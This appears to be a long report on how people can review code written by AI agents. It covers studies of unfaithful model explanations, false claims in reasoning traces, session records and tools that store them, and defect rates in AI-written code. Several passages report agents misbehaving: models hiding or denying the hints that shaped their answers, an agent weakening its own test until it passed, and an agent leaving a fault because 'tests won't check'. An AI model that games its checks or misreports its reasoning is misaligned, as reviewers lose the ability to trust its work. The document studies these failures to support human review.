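Turpin and colleagues demonstrated the problem in 2023 with multiple-choice questions. They biased the prompt towards a particular answer, for example by including examples in which the correct option was always the same. The models chose that answer more often, but their written reasoning gave other grounds and did not mention the bias. *Can We Trust AI Explanations?* (2026) describes later cases in which reasoning models even denied seeing hints that had influenced their answers.

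Zaman and Srivastava (2025), in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, object that an explanation that omits a hint may be incomplete but still right about the rest. In their version of the experiment, with three small models, at least 80% of the explanations did not mention a hint that had changed the answer. They then tested these explanations in other ways, such as replacing the written reasoning with an ellipsis to see whether the answer changed. For some models, more than half of the explanations passed such a test, so the written reasoning had played a part in the answer.

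They also generated many explanations for the same question. When the hint was a Stanford professor's opinion, one model had a roughly 90% chance of mentioning it at least once in 16 attempts. When the hint was in the metadata or consisted of black squares beside an option, further attempts hardly helped. A reviewer who asks several times may therefore learn about more of the influences on a change, but could still miss the one that matters.

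The best evidence in favour of models' explanations comes from Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*. They reasoned that a faithful explanation should help an observer predict what the model will do in similar cases. For example, a model judges whether a patient has heart disease and explains its answer. A second model, the predictor, then has to predict the first model's answer for a similar patient, once without the explanation and once with it. The researchers measured how much of the possible improvement the explanation provided:

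gain = (accuracy with explanation − accuracy without) ÷ (1 − accuracy without)

If the predictor is right 70% of the time without the explanation and 79% with it, it has gained 9 of a possible 30 percentage points, or 30%.

Across 18 models and 7,000 pairs of cases, the gain ranged from 11% to 37%. Mayne and colleagues also replaced each explanation with one from a different model that gave the same answer. The models' own explanations were more useful by 1.7 to 4.3 percentage points, even when the other model was stronger. Models therefore seem to have some information about their own decisions that an outside model lacks. However, between 5% and 15% of the explanations led all five predictors to the wrong answer. In one such case, GPT-5.2 let a car hit four men rather than swerve into four women, citing the principle that it should not take active measures, but it did swerve when the men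 and women switched places.

This is a slight reason to ask the model that wrote the code, rather than another model, when the reviewer wants to predict what the first model will do elsewhere. For example, if the model says it set a time limit by adding two seconds to the slowest response it expected, the reviewer can check whether its other time limits follow the same rule. But the experiments involved yes-or-no decisions about short descriptions of people and situations, not code. The models also gave the answer and the explanation together, so it is unclear whether a new session that starts from the diff would have the same advantage.

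It may eventually be possible to train models to explain themselves more faithfully. Cheah, Siegel and colleagues (2026), in *Training Large Language Models for Self-Explanation Faithfulness*, inserted phrases into questions and rewarded two small models for mentioning a phrase only if it had changed their answer. The correlation between a phrase's influence on the answer and its appearance in the explanation rose from near zero to as much as 0.66. The improvement carried over to new sets of questions, but only weakly, or not at all, to a different kind of phrase. A different training method, applied to code, had a worse result. The models in Ananthula and Kumarappan (2026), *Decodable but Not Faithful*, learned to represent correct facts about programs internally but wrote fluent explanations of unrelated algorithms. These models were tiny by current standards, so the result illustrates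 a possible failure but isn't evidence about today's agents.

### Testing the stated reason

A reason sometimes contains a testable claim. Rastogi (2026), in *Does a model's stated reason for rejecting a candidate do any work?*, asked small open models to choose among several candidates and state what was missing from the profile of one they had rejected. Rastogi then added the missing fact to the profile and asked again. For comparison, Rastogi also tested a version of the profile with an irrelevant sentence of about the same length.

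In one set of models, adding the missing fact changed the choice more often than adding an irrelevant sentence did. When only one of the two changed the choice, it was the missing fact about 3.6 times as often as the irrelevant sentence. A second set showed no clear effect. In another run, an irrelevant sentence had more influence in the rejected candidate's profile than in the profile of a candidate the model had not mentioned, so some of the change may have come from drawing attention to the rejected candidate. In about 32% of the specific rejections, the model said something was missing that was in the profile.

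A reviewer can easily check for that last kind of error. If the agent explains that it did not use the project's existing retry function because the function has no time limit, the reviewer can open the function and see whether it has one. To find out whether this was the agent's real reason, someone would have to change the function and run the agent again, preferably several times, which is seldom worth doing for one pull request.

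*Precedent or Intent?* (2026) reports larger experiments of this kind, which found that agents follow existing code in the repository over their own usual choices. Code close to the edit had more influence than similar code elsewhere, and a file's location alone could determine whether an agent adopted its approach. The ten seconds may therefore come from a neighbouring file. Searching nearby code for the same number is faster than questioning the model and gives the reviewer something to examine, although a match does not prove that the agent copied it.

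### When the reviewer can see the chain of thought

If an open-weight model wrote the change and the submitter saved the full output, the reviewer can also check the chain of thought for false statements about the code. The reviewer can do this even if the chain of thought does not faithfully describe the model's computation. If an agent wrote that a function checks permissions and the function does not, the reviewer should know.

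To get the count of false statements cited earlier, Wang and colleagues gave two DeepSeek and two Qwen models the same 100 tasks from SWE-bench Pro, a benchmark of real programming problems. A language model extracted the claims about each task from the chain of thought. An agent then checked every claim against the original repository and documentation. The researchers reviewed 896 of the claims the agent had judged false and agreed with 86.3% of the judgements. They did not look for false claims the agent had missed, so their figure of 9.6% is a minimum.

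The models were better at understanding the task than the code. They were wrong in 5.5% of claims about what the task required, 13.5% of claims about how the existing code worked, and 14.7% of claims that a fix would work. The benchmark describes the required behaviour in detail, so models may misunderstand a vague issue more often. Only 11.3% of the confirmed false claims referred to the wrong thing or to something that did not exist. More than half were about the right function, field or requirement but misstated what it did or had to do. For example, one agent added a method to validate some settings and claimed that the program would call it when loading them. The program called such methods only for the top-level sections of the settings, so it still accepted invalid values.

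Of the 400 sessions, 188 ended with an incorrect change. For each of these, one of two researchers worked out how to correct the code and then searched the chain of thought for false claims related to the defects. They found at least one such claim in 127 sessions, about two thirds. But nearly all the successful sessions contained false claims too. The failed sessions had more, 25.2 on average against 17.9, mainly because they contained more claims overall. Only about one in 26 false claims in the failed sessions was directly linked to a defect, so counting false claims is of little use for judging a change.

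The researchers then replayed the failed sessions and corrected one of the linked claims just before the agent submitted its work. The agent fixed the related defect in 162 of 182 cases, usually with a small edit. Only 21 corrections were enough to complete the task, because other defects remained or the tests did not cover the fixed one. Wang and colleagues consider this confirmation that the false claims caused the defects, but the evidence is weaker than that. The correction also told the agent what was wrong, so the agent might have fixed the defect even if the false claim had not caused it. The result does suggest that a reviewer who finds such a claim can get the defect fixed by pointing out the error.

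For a reviewer, these results suggest working from the diff to the chain of thought:

- For each important block of the diff, find the claims that must be true for it to work. Ignore errors that the agent later corrected or that the final code does not depend on.
- Check claims about existing code and about the fix by running the code. Confirming that a function exists is not enough.
- Compare claims about requirements with the original request. Two thirds of the false ones were too broad or left something out.
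- Search for signs of guessing and shortcuts. One agent had to reserve certain tags for privileged users and wondered whether capital letters mattered. It decided "Probably exact", but the program converted all tags to lower case, so anyone could create the reserved tag "locked" by typing "LOCKED". Another agent left a fault in place because "tests won't check".

A chain of thought without false claims does not show that the change is correct. In 61 of the 188 failed sessions, the researchers found no false claim directly linked to a defect. Some defects arose while the agent was editing. One agent correctly planned to move a function to a new file, but deleted it from the old file and never added it to the new one.

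It is unclear how much a reviewer would gain from this work. The researchers knew from failed tests where to look, and they did not measure how often phrases such as "probably" precede a defect. Reviewers also have more to read with newer models. The newer DeepSeek model solved 64 of the 100 tasks, compared with 43 for the older one, but it wrote 3.8 times as much and made 60% more false claims.

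### People also invent reasons

Human developers' explanations of their own code may be no more reliable than a model's. *LLMs Should Not Yet Be Credited with Decision Explanation* (Wang, 2026), a paper about using models to explain human decisions, cites psychological research showing that people may lack direct access to the processes behind their judgements. In some experiments, people gave convincing reasons for choices that the experimenters had secretly altered. A developer who says that ten seconds leaves a safety margin may likewise have copied the number from another file and thought of the margin afterwards.

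The objection is a good reason not to rely on human authors' explanations either. But reviewers mainly need information about the change, such as a customer complaint, a measurement of the bank's server or a design that failed, and seldom need an accurate account of the author's thinking. A human author may remember these things even if they are wrong about why they settled on ten, and the reviewer can ask to see the complaint or the measurement. A model without the session record may still give an answer that sounds just as well informed. Asking for evidence is therefore useful with both, but a human author is more likely to know something that was never written down.

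### Using an explanation as a source of claims to test

Herrewijnen and colleagues propose treating a model's explanation as an argument for a person to evaluate rather than as an account of how the model reached its decision. They also warn that acting on an unfaithful explanation is unsafe. A code reviewer can avoid this problem by acting on the result of a test instead. An invented reason may contain a true and useful fact about the bank's server, while a faithful one may show that the agent relied on a false assumption. Either way, the reviewer learns more by checking the claim than by deciding whether to believe the explanation.

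Suppose the reviewer asks why the agent chose ten seconds and wrote new retry code. The model answers that the bank's server takes up to eight seconds at busy times, that the existing retry function has no time limit, and that retrying cannot charge a customer twice. The reviewer checks each claim:

- The shop's logs show that the server took 14 seconds last Saturday. Ten seconds is too short.
- The existing retry function does accept a time limit. The agent should use it.
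- A test that makes the first two requests fail produces a single charge. The claim holds in that case, and the test can go into the project.

The reviewer now has two changes to request and a new test, without knowing why the model wrote ten.

A reviewer can get more testable claims by asking what the code assumes about the bank's server, which input would make it fail, and which parts the agent has not run. If asked "Is this correct?", the model is likely to offer reassurance. The messages the agent wrote during its session can provide similar leads. If the model gives a reason that nobody can check, for example that the bank's contract requires a ten-second limit, the reviewer should not count it in favour of the change and should add it to the list of unknowns for the person who made the request.

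## Reading the record of the model's work session

An agent also makes claims in the messages it writes while it works. A reviewer who has the session record can check these claims against what happened, even without the chain of thought.

### What a session record holds

Luo, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Diffs Are Cheap, Show Me the Trajectory*, write a session record as a sequence:

```
τ = ⟨ u0, (m1, c1, o1), ..., (mk, ck, ok), m_final ⟩
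```

The record τ starts with the user's request, u0. Then come k rounds, each with a message from the agent (m), a tool call such as a search, an edit or a command (c), and the output of that call (o). The agent's closing message, m_final, ends the record. For the checkout change, it might contain the following:

| Part | Example | Use in review |
|---|---|---|
| Request | "Make the checkout cope with a slow bank server" | Shows what the change should achieve |
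| Message | "The shop charges the card after the rates arrive, so retrying is safe" | An assumption to test |
| Tool call | A search for other code that fetches rates | Shows what the agent did and where it looked |
| Output | "1 failed, 41 passed" | Shows what happened |
| Closing message | "Customers can pay even when the bank is slow" | A claim to compare with the outputs |

In *Understanding Software Engineering Agents*, Bouzenia and Pradel (2025) divided 120 records from three agents into thoughts, actions and results, and labelled how these parts fitted together. Two of their labels describe faults that a reviewer can look for. In a misalignment, the agent's action does not follow from the thought before it. In a misinterpretation, the agent misreads a result, for example by concluding that it has fixed a bug just after a test failed. Misalignments were rare but strongly correlated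 with failure or higher cost. The three agents solved only about 27% of their tasks, so current agents may make these mistakes less often.

### Which questions a record can answer

Estes and colleagues rated how well a record meets each of their eleven information needs. A record directly meets only one, provenance. It partly meets nine others, for which it holds signals that a reviewer has to interpret. It contains nothing about the last, specialised expertise.

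They propose a program that would extract these signals by fixed rules and post a short summary on the pull request. The first two columns of the table below give their rules, and the third adds what the reviewer still has to judge.

| Need | What the program would extract | What remains to judge |
|---|---|---|
| Necessity | Whether the agent saw a failure before its first edit | Does the project want the fix? |
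| Understanding and rationale | The agent's stated reasoning before each edit it kept | Is the reasoning correct? |
| Alternatives | Edits the agent undid, and the checks it ran afterwards | Did it overlook a better option? |
| Code context | Files it read but did not change, and search results it never opened | Do the unopened results matter? |
| Verification | Checks after the last edit: what they ran, who wrote them, how they ended, and whether the agent altered them between runs | Do they exercise the change? |
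| Impact and completeness | Whether the agent looked for other code that uses the changed part, and which requirements it never acted on | Does the other code still work? |
| Agreement of description and code | Claims in the closing message, compared with recorded events | Are the claims about behaviour true? |
| Splitting | Edits grouped by the sub-goal they served | Might the team want one group without the other? |

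The rule about necessity works best for bug fixes. If the agent reproduced the checkout failure before editing anything, the reviewer knows the fault existed in that version of the code. If the agent never reproduced the failure, it may have fixed something else. The rule is of little use for new features, which have no failure to reproduce.

Applying the verification rule can reveal things that a diff doesn't show. Suppose the checkout's "slow server" test simulates a server that answers immediately, and the record shows how it got that way. The agent first set the time limit to five seconds and wrote a test in which the server took eight. The test failed. The agent removed the delay from the test, saw it pass, and only then raised the limit to ten. The diff contains a new test and a new limit, and the project's automated checks pass. The reviewer learns from the record that the agent wrote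 the check itself and weakened it between runs.

Each item in the summary would cite the step it came from. A second program would check that the step exists and contains the quoted text, but not that the conclusion drawn from it is right. The summary would also label the agent's reasoning as the agent's explanation, to separate it from recorded facts. Estes and colleagues plan to give reviewers either the diff alone, the raw record or the extracted summary. Their main measure would be how often reviewers approve incorrect changes.

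### An assumption that a test refuted

Luo and colleagues give an example from cattrs, a Python library that turns plain data such as dictionaries into typed objects. For instance, it can turn a dictionary in which x is the text "1" into an object of type Inner whose field x is the number 1. A developer can customise this conversion by registering a hook, a function that cattrs calls whenever it builds an object of a given type. The request was for partial structuring, in which cattrs keeps the valid fields and reports the errors if some fields cannot be converted.

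The agent, GPT-5.5 running in OpenAI's Codex CLI, decided to write a separate conversion path and leave the existing one unchanged. At step 8 it wrote that the new path could still pass individual fields to the registered hooks, "which preserves custom hook behavior".

A second model, acting as reviewer, read this message and checked whether the new path really called the hooks. It registered a hook that ignores its input and always returns an object containing 999. Then it ran the old and the new method on the same data. In simplified form:

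```
data = {"x": "1"}
converter.structure(data, Inner).x                  # 999
converter.partial_structure(data, Inner).value.x    # 1, should be 999
```

The new method converted the text directly instead of calling the hook as the old one did, so any developer who relied on a hook would have got wrong results without an error message. The fault is easy to miss in ordinary use because 1 looks like the right conversion of "1".

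A reviewer who knows cattrs well might have tested the hooks anyway. For anyone else, the message pointed to the feature that the new path could break. But the message was false, and it helped only because the reviewer tested its claim. A reviewer who believed it would have had less reason to check the hooks than one who had never read the record.

### How much records help a reviewing model

To find out whether such leads help in general, Luo and colleagues needed code changes with both a session record and review comments. They found few human comments in public projects that store their agents' sessions, so they had a model write the comments instead.

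They used the 113 tasks of DeepSWE, a benchmark drawn from 91 repositories. Each task has a reference solution that the agents do not see. Three combinations of model and tool each attempted every task, producing 339 implementations. GPT-5.6 Sol then compared each implementation with the reference solution and described the problems it inferred, producing 882 reference comments.

The researchers had tried the method on 100 pull requests by people, with GPT-5.5 writing the comments. On average it recovered 102 of the 126 comments that human reviewers had made. That test was probably easier, because the model compared the author's first version with the version the project merged after review, so many of the differences were things a reviewer had asked for. A DeepSWE reference solution is written separately from the agent's code and may differ from it where neither is wrong.

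GPT-5.6 Sol also reviewed the implementations, through Codex CLI and through GitHub Copilot CLI. For each of the six combinations of code source and review tool, the researchers measured recall, the share of reference comments whose problem the reviewer also raised. For example, a reviewer that raised 99 of 355 problems had a recall of 27.89%. The reviewer always had the diff and the repository. The table compares reviews that used only these with reviews that also used the full record, only the request and the agent's messages, or a map of questions drawn from the record.

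| Model that wrote the code | Review tool | Diff only | Full record | Messages | Evidence-linked map |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | Codex CLI | 27.89% | 31.55% | 36.06% | 36.34% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | Codex CLI | 16.22% | 15.14% | 16.76% | 18.92% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | Codex CLI | 26.90% | 28.95% | 30.41% | 36.26% |
| GPT-5.5 | Copilot CLI | 26.76% | 33.52% | 37.46% | 38.31% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | Copilot CLI | 16.76% | 16.22% | 21.62% | 18.38% |
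| Gemini 3.8 Flash | Copilot CLI | 23.68% | 29.82% | 31.87% | 33.92% |
| Mean | | 23.03% | 25.87% | 29.03% | 30.35% |

The full record raised mean recall by less than three percentage points. For code by GPT-5.6 Sol, recall fell by two comments out of 185 in one review tool and by one comment in the other. These drops could easily be chance, so the full record probably made no difference there. The reason is unclear, but GPT-5.6 Sol's code had only about half as many reference comments as the other models' code, and the remaining problems may have been harder to find by any method.

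Access to the record also did not mean that the reviewer read it. When the researchers checked what the reviewing model had opened, it came to only about 10% of the text. They therefore tested four other ways of using the record:

- Messages. The reviewer gets the request and everything the agent wrote to the user, without tool calls or outputs.
- Self-selected signals. The reviewer gets the full record and, before looking at the code, picks out whatever seems useful.
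- Evidence-linked map. Before looking at the code, the reviewer turns the record into a list of questions. Each priority question cites the recorded events behind it and names a place in the code, a case that might fail and a check to run. The reviewer then runs up to ten checks and also makes a separate pass through the code.
- Code first. The reviewer examines the code, then uses the record to challenge its own first assessment.

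| Method | Mean recall | Recall of problems that explain a failed task | Median minutes per review | Median cost per review |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Diff only | 23.03% | 22.90% | 1.9–2.4 | $0.36–0.56 |
| Messages | 29.03% | 30.81% | 1.9–2.9 | $0.45–0.60 |
| Self-selected signals | 27.83% | 31.65% | 2.2–3.4 | $0.60–0.91 |
| Evidence-linked map | 30.35% | 40.40% | 3.2–7.1 | $1.13–2.06 |
| Code first | 27.08% | 32.49% | 2.6–4.1 | $0.71–1.06 |

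The ranges for time and cost cover the six configurations. The map had the highest recall in four configurations and tied for highest in a fifth. Its lead over the messages is less certain, because the two methods tied at 36.71% when the researchers repeated one configuration three times. The diff alone reached 27.14%. Reviewing with the messages costs hardly more than a plain review, so it is a sensible default for routine changes.

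The map raised recall most on problems that explained why an implementation failed its task, from 22.90% to 40.40%. These are the problems a reviewer most needs to find, but there were only 51, or about 17 for each model that wrote code, so finding one more or one fewer changes the recall in a configuration by about six points. On the 829 other comments that the researchers classified, recall rose from 22.79% to 29.73%.

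A more basic flaw in the comparison is that the reviewer with only the diff did not get the task description, while every version of the record included it. Part of the gain may therefore come from knowing the request, which a reviewer could have without any record. Two findings suggest that this does not explain the whole gain. The full record begins with the request but helped much less than the messages did, although the researchers do not report whether the reviewer read that part. Almost 99% of the 4,928 questions in the maps cited tool calls or their outputs. Neither finding settles the matter, and the natural control would have been a review with the diff and the request but no record. A reviewer who already knows the intent should expect a smaller benefit from the record than the table suggests.

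Recall also does not measure false alarms, so a reviewer could raise it by commenting on everything. That does not seem to have happened here. Across the six configurations, reviewers wrote 1,945 comments with the diff alone and 1,994 with the map, while the number of reference comments they matched rose from 428 to 574. But nobody judged whether the unmatched comments were valid, so the time a developer would have spent on wrong ones is unknown.

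GPT-5.6 Sol wrote the reference comments, reviewed the code and decided which comments matched. Human reviewers may notice different problems and may find a record more or less useful than the model did. The map missed about 70% of the reference comments, and in every configuration the plain review of the diff found some that the map did not. For GPT-5.5's code in Codex CLI, 71 problems were found by both methods, 58 only with the map and 28 only in the plain review. Any two runs would differ somewhat, but the problems found only in the plain review are a reason to read the code as well.

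### Reading the code first or the record first

Model reviewers seem to perform about equally well whether they read the record or the code first. The fairest comparison is between self-selected signals and code first, since both give the reviewer the full record and neither prescribes a detailed format. Their mean recall differed by less than one percentage point. The map also starts with the record, but it adds so much other structure that its higher score cannot be attributed to the order.

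There is no such comparison for human reviewers, and the agent's account may influence them. Estes and colleagues cite research on programs that choose the best of several patches. The programs chose better with the session records, but the agent's reasoning could mislead them. A person who reads a confident explanation first may likewise see the code as the agent described it. Until someone tests this, a cautious reviewer would read the request, then the code, and write down any doubts before opening the record.

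Few people will read a whole record, and there is little reason to think they should. Estes and colleagues also cite work by Guo in which the full record did not give the best tradeoff between catching incorrect changes and rejecting correct ones. A reviewer without an extraction tool can search the record for three things.

The first is any message with a claim that existing behaviour will stay the same, like the one about hooks in cattrs. The reviewer should test that behaviour directly.

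Another is a failed check followed by a repair, which is a good reason to test similar cases. In a task for FastAPI, a Python framework for web services, the agent had to add a setting that developers could enable, disable or leave unspecified. FastAPI groups web addresses into routers, which can contain other routers, and an unspecified setting should take its value from the outer router. One of the agent's tests failed because the wrong setting took priority. The agent repaired the code, and all 11 tests in that group passed. The evidence-linked map listed the repair as a sign that priority was hard to get right, and included a proposal to test it with nested routers. The reviewer left the setting unspecified on two inner levels and enabled it on the outermost. The program should have responded normally, but it returned an error. The code had changed "unspecified" to "disabled" while copying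 the inner router, so the outer setting had no effect.

The session record shows whether the agent changed the code after its last test run. If it did, its report that the tests passed applies to an earlier version.

A reviewer who gets only the messages can do the first of these but can't reliably do the other two, because the failures and test runs are in the tool outputs. The messages are quicker to read, but they contain only the agent's own account. It makes sense to start with them and ask for the commands and outputs behind any claim that matters.

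### Tools that store sessions with the code

A reviewer can use a record only if someone kept it, and several tools now do this automatically. *Hello Entire World* (Dohmke, 2026) announced the company Entire and its free command-line tool, which runs in the background while a developer works with Claude Code, Codex, Cursor or one of several other agents. When the developer or the agent saves a commit, a named version of the code, the tool stores the prompts, transcript, tool calls and list of changed files on a separate branch of the repository and links them to that commit. An experimental command traces a line of code back to the prompt and session that produced it. According to Entire's documentation, the tool can also have a model summarise each session's intent, outcome and open items. The summary is quick to read, but it adds a second model's account to the first's.

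In October 2026 Entire opened its own site for hosting and reviewing code. Bishop (2026), in *Former GitHub CEO launches rival platform built for AI coding agents*, reports that Entire replaces the pull request with Trails, in which AI agents score each change so that developers can merge it without reading every line. The sample screen on Entire's *The Git forge for agents* shows scores for risk, test coverage and "intent drift", with links to the agent's session. Dohmke (2026), in *How Version Control Will Evolve for the Agent Boom*, argues that storing sessions with the code will make review much faster, and calls this a hypothesis. The results from Luo and colleagues support only a weaker version of this hypothesis, since reviews with the record took at least as long as reviews without it.

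Delta, the Zed tool in which reviewers open the agent's conversation, keeps more detail. Scandurra's *Building fine-grained version control for agents with Rust and Durable Objects* (2026) describes its database, which stores every edit between commits and links each one to the conversation that led to it. Reviewers can return to any intermediate state of the files, so they can still see an edit that the agent made and later undid. In the checkout example, the reviewer could open the slow-server test as it was before the agent removed the delay. Zed's *Introducing Delta* (2026) adds that transcripts are kept whole and that reviewers can comment on any line.

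Delta has been in public beta since mid-September 2026 and is free for now. Sobo (2026) explains in *Replacing Pull Requests with Delta* that each review gets its own copy of the files, so a reviewer can try changes without changing the original. A team can keep using an ordinary repository alongside Delta. Lyons (2026) reports in *The Diff* that support for Anthropic's agent was at first the most requested missing feature, and that Delta's latest update added it.

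*TraceCoder* (Alssadi, Syed and colleagues, 2026) describes a research prototype in which models write a program, test it and repair it in up to six rounds. Whenever a repair changes a piece of code, the system stores the failed test, its output and the model's explanation with that piece. The output comes straight from the test run, so the model cannot misreport it, although a model also writes the tests. A viewer colours the code by how often it changed and shows the history of each piece when the reader points at it. In 30 small programming tasks, about 30% of the pieces had such a history. The rest dated from the first draft and had no recorded failure to explain them. The experiments used much older models and short programs, and the method is untested at the scale of a real project.

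### What to remove and how long to keep the rest

If a team stores a session record with the code, the passwords and private details in it can become public. InfoQ's *Claude Code Has Been Leaking Secrets through its "Don't Ask Again" Feature* (2026) reports that the security company Apiiro found 1,122 secrets, such as access keys, in public repositories, in a settings file where Claude Code saves approved commands. Apiiro found another 1,160 in a shared settings file, in older versions of the repositories and in stored agent transcripts. InfoQ does not give a separate figure for the transcripts.

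Before storing a session, Entire removes the secrets it recognises, a process it describes as "best-effort". Anyone can read sessions stored in a public repository. A project can store them in a separate private repository instead, but then outside reviewers lose access too. Threads in Delta stay private until their owner shares them, and then only invited people can read them.

Luo and colleagues recommend scanning a record for secrets before anyone analyses or shares it, and limiting access to people who are already allowed to see the code and data in it. They apply the same rules to summaries and maps, because text quoted from a log can include a password. Whoever removes something should leave a marker in its place, or a reviewer may think a command produced no output when someone actually deleted the output.

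How long to keep a record depends mostly on risk, since storage costs little. TraceCoder's databases typically took up 52 to 68 kilobytes, though for very small programs, and Zed's *Xanadu Was Waiting for Agents* argues that storage is now cheap enough to keep every version of everything. The risk is that a secret the scan missed stays exposed for as long as the record exists. No study has compared retention periods. A reviewer needs the record at least until the merge decision, and it remains useful while the team expects follow-up fixes, because whoever makes them can look up what the agent tried. Deleting the record later is difficult if it is in the same repository as the code, since every copy of a repository normally includes its history. A team that wants to be able to delete full records should store them separately from the start and attach to the pull request only the redacted steps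 that the reviewer relied on.

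## Which defects to look for

Even with a clear statement of intent and a session record, a reviewer has to read the diff. Few people can read every line with equal care, so it helps to know which mistakes models often make. Researchers have looked for these mistakes by comparing human and AI versions of the same function, comparing AI and human code in the same projects, asking maintainers which changes they would merge, and tracking what happened to code after it was merged. Each method measures something different, and some of the results conflict.

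### Human and AI versions of the same function

In *What is the Difference Between Me and You?*, Improta, Liguori and Cotroneo (2026) collected 787,562 functions (named pieces of a program that each do one job) that people had written in Python, Java and C. They gave three language models each function's description and first line and had them write the rest. They then checked every version with static analysers, which search code for suspicious patterns without running it. Because people and models worked from the same descriptions, differences between their tasks can't explain the results.

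The models' functions were about half as long as the human ones. Neither the human code nor the models' code consistently had fewer defect warnings. In Java, the human functions produced 202,129 warnings, and the models' totals ranged from 123,180 to 242,437. But the kinds of warning differed. Many of the warnings about human Java code were for overly complicated logic, and almost half of those about human Python code were for using another component's internal parts, which developers often do on purpose.

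The models often left parameters unused. A parameter is a value that a function receives from the code that calls it. The analyser found about 27,000 unused parameters in the human Python functions, against 33,000, 112,000 and 213,000 in the models' versions. In the online shop, such a defect could look like this:

```
def fetch_rates(timeout):
    return bank.get("/rates")
```

The checkout code still calls `fetch_rates(timeout=10)`, but the function ignores `timeout`. A reviewer who sees only the call would assume that the shop waits ten seconds. In the experiment, the parameters came from the human version, so an unused parameter may mean that the model left out something the original did.

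Security depended heavily on the programming language. The table gives the share of functions with at least one security warning. The GPT column covers two OpenAI models, GPT-3.5 Turbo for Python and Java and gpt-oss-20B for C.

| Language | People | GPT | DeepSeek-Coder | Qwen2.5-Coder |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Python | 5.6% | 8.0% | 8.0% | 5.7% |
| Java | 3.0% | 8.2% | 19.6% | 6.1% |
| C | 8.9% | 9.4% | 9.1% | 6.7% |

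In Python, much of the difference came from command injection, where an attacker can make the program run commands typed into an input field. The analyser flagged it 13,419 times in GPT's code and 2,243 times in the human code. In Java, DeepSeek-Coder's functions wrote sensitive information to log files about eight times as often as the human ones.

In C, the models' code had fewer buffer overflows, in which a program writes past the end of the memory reserved for some data. It had more race conditions, in which something changes after a program checks it but before the program uses it. Qwen's good result in C is partly misleading, because 16% of its C functions were empty or invalid and the analyser couldn't flag defects in them.

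Improta and colleagues conclude that human C functions had more severe warnings than the models', reversing the usual order, with 13,565 in the human functions and between 5,941 and 11,491 in each model's. But the human functions were also more than twice as long. Dividing the published totals by average length gives roughly 1.8 severe warnings per thousand lines for people, 1.5 for GPT, 1.9 for Qwen and 5.8 for DeepSeek, which removes most of the human disadvantage. Counting per function is fairer if both versions do the same job, and counting per line is fairer if the shorter one leaves part of it out. Improta and colleagues believe that the models omitted error handling and unusual cases, but they did not run the functions to check.

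Short, simple code is not necessarily safer. Once the researchers accounted for length, complexity measures had little relation to the number of security warnings, so a reviewer has no good reason to skim a function because it looks straightforward.

The models in the experiment saw none of the surrounding program and could not run anything, whereas a coding agent can read the repository, run the tests and correct its mistakes. The models are also old, so the researchers tested a newer one, Claude Opus 4.8, on 600 tasks. The analysers reported defects in about two thirds of its answers and security problems in about a third, mainly injection and race conditions or similar timing faults. The tasks came from a collection chosen because earlier code for them had produced many warnings, so these rates do not apply to ordinary work, but they show that a much stronger model still makes some of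 the same kinds of mistake. The warnings are also unconfirmed, since an analyser often can't tell whether an attacker could reach the suspicious line.

### AI code in real repositories

In real projects, the differences in structure seem to be smaller. For *A Large-Scale Comprehensive Measurement of AI-Generated Code in Real-World Repositories*, Mao, Zhao and colleagues (2026) searched public code for comments in which developers credited a model, such as "generated by ChatGPT". They extracted 42,792 functions that a model had probably written. For each one, they looked for up to two human-written functions of similar length in the same repository, preferably in a nearby folder and from before the project's first known use of AI.

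Across more than 50 measures of the code itself, the two groups differed much less than in laboratory studies. Mao and colleagues suggest this is because developers use AI carefully for real work. Developers may also have corrected the code or discarded the worst of it before saving, in which case the sample would show what people accept from models rather than what models write. The AI code had more comments, but this is hard to interpret because the researchers used comments to find the code. Security differences again depended on the programming language.

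The AI code also reused less code across files. *More Code, Less Reuse* (January 2026) reports a similar tendency in agents' pull requests. Suppose an agent writes a new retry function for the checkout although the project already has one, and both can charge a customer twice. If someone later fixes only the old function, the checkout will still have the bug. The new function looks reasonable in the diff, so the reviewer has to search the repository to notice the duplicate.

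More recently, Xia and Miller (2026), in *Do These Violent Delights Have Violent Ends?*, studied commits to 182 public repositories with regular contributions from agents between May 2025 and May 2026. They ran an analyser on the changed files before and after each commit to count the warnings the commit added. Per changed line of source code, agents' commits added 1.14 times as many security warnings as people's, and 1.51 times as many severe ones. Per changed line in the files that list a project's libraries, agents' commits added 1.10 times as many libraries with known vulnerabilities.

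These comparisons account for differences between repositories, and the agents worked under normal conditions. It is less clear how many of the warnings mattered. Later security fixes changed agents' lines at 1.20 times the rate for human lines, but the 95% confidence interval (roughly, the range of values that fit the data) is 0.82 to 1.75, so there may be no difference. Many of the warnings may have been harmless, or nobody may have fixed the problems yet.

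### What maintainers would reject

Analysers and tests can't show whether a change suits the project. In a March 2026 study by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, four maintainers reviewed 296 pull requests. They would not have merged about half of those that passed the automated tests.

This result shows that passing tests was a poor substitute for review, at least for the agents in the study, which dated from mid-2024 to late 2025. Reviewers can't infer from it how often current agents' changes deserve rejection. The study also had only four maintainers, and another four might have had different standards. A refusal to merge doesn't always mean that the code is defective, since many changes in the earlier studies were rejected as duplicates.

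### Fixes after merging

Some defects become visible only after a project has merged the change. In *Who Finishes the Job?*, Takerngsaksiri, Duong and Barnett (2026) looked for later pull requests that repaired a merged one. They counted as a candidate any fix made in the same repository within 30 days that edited at least one of the same files. Of 4,505 merged pull requests by agents, 22.9% had a candidate. A language model then judged whether each candidate repaired the specific change or only touched the same file, which left 4.5% with a verified fix. A researcher checked a sample of the fixes the model had confirmed and found that it was right about 90% of them.

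The researchers compared agents with people only over the period covered by their data on both groups. Verified fixes followed 74 of 2,012 merges by agents (3.68%) and 95 of 4,063 by people (2.34%). Within the same repositories, the odds of a fix were 1.62 times as high for agents, with a confidence interval from 1.10 to 2.39. Odds and rates are almost the same for events this rare, so an agent's merge was roughly 1.6 times as likely to need a fix. The absolute difference was between one and two merges in a hundred.

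Half of the fixes made within 30 days came in the first week. A high number of commits, which a reviewer can easily see before merging, was one warning sign. Among agents' pull requests in the same repository that changed the same number of files, one with ten times as many commits had 6.1 times the odds of a later fix, though the extra commits may only mean that the task was hard.

Xia and Miller also found that within 180 days, bug fixes had changed 4.0% of the lines that agents added, compared with 2.7% of the lines that people added. After accounting for the repository and file type, they estimated that the bug-fix rate for agents' lines was 1.51 times the rate for people's. Overall, lines by agents and people were about equally likely to change, so a count of all changes would have hidden the difference.

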